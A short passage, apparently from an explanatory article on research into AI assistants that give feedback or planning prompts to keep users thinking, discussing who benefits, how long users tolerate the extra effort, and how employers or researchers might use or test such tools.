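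Feedback might also help the people who need it most. Participants who were less confident or who disliked effortful thinking requested more answers, and the researchers found no evidence that feedback worked less well for them. But a message after every fraction problem, even if tolerable for half an hour, might become infuriating after a month.

Workers may accept the extra effort more readily if it is temporary. Those who used the planning interface spent about 11 more minutes on their first brief but no extra time on the second, and they still did better on it. An employer could include one or two such exercises in training without requiring staff to keep using the interface. Employers can also require a second check of important work, whatever tool staff prefer.

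None of this shows what people would do if they were free to leave. Researchers could give people two assistants for a month each, one with feedback and one without, then let them keep the one they preferred. If most people dropped the one with feedback, it could still be useful in schools and workplaces that choose the tools, but it would do little for someone using AI alone at home.
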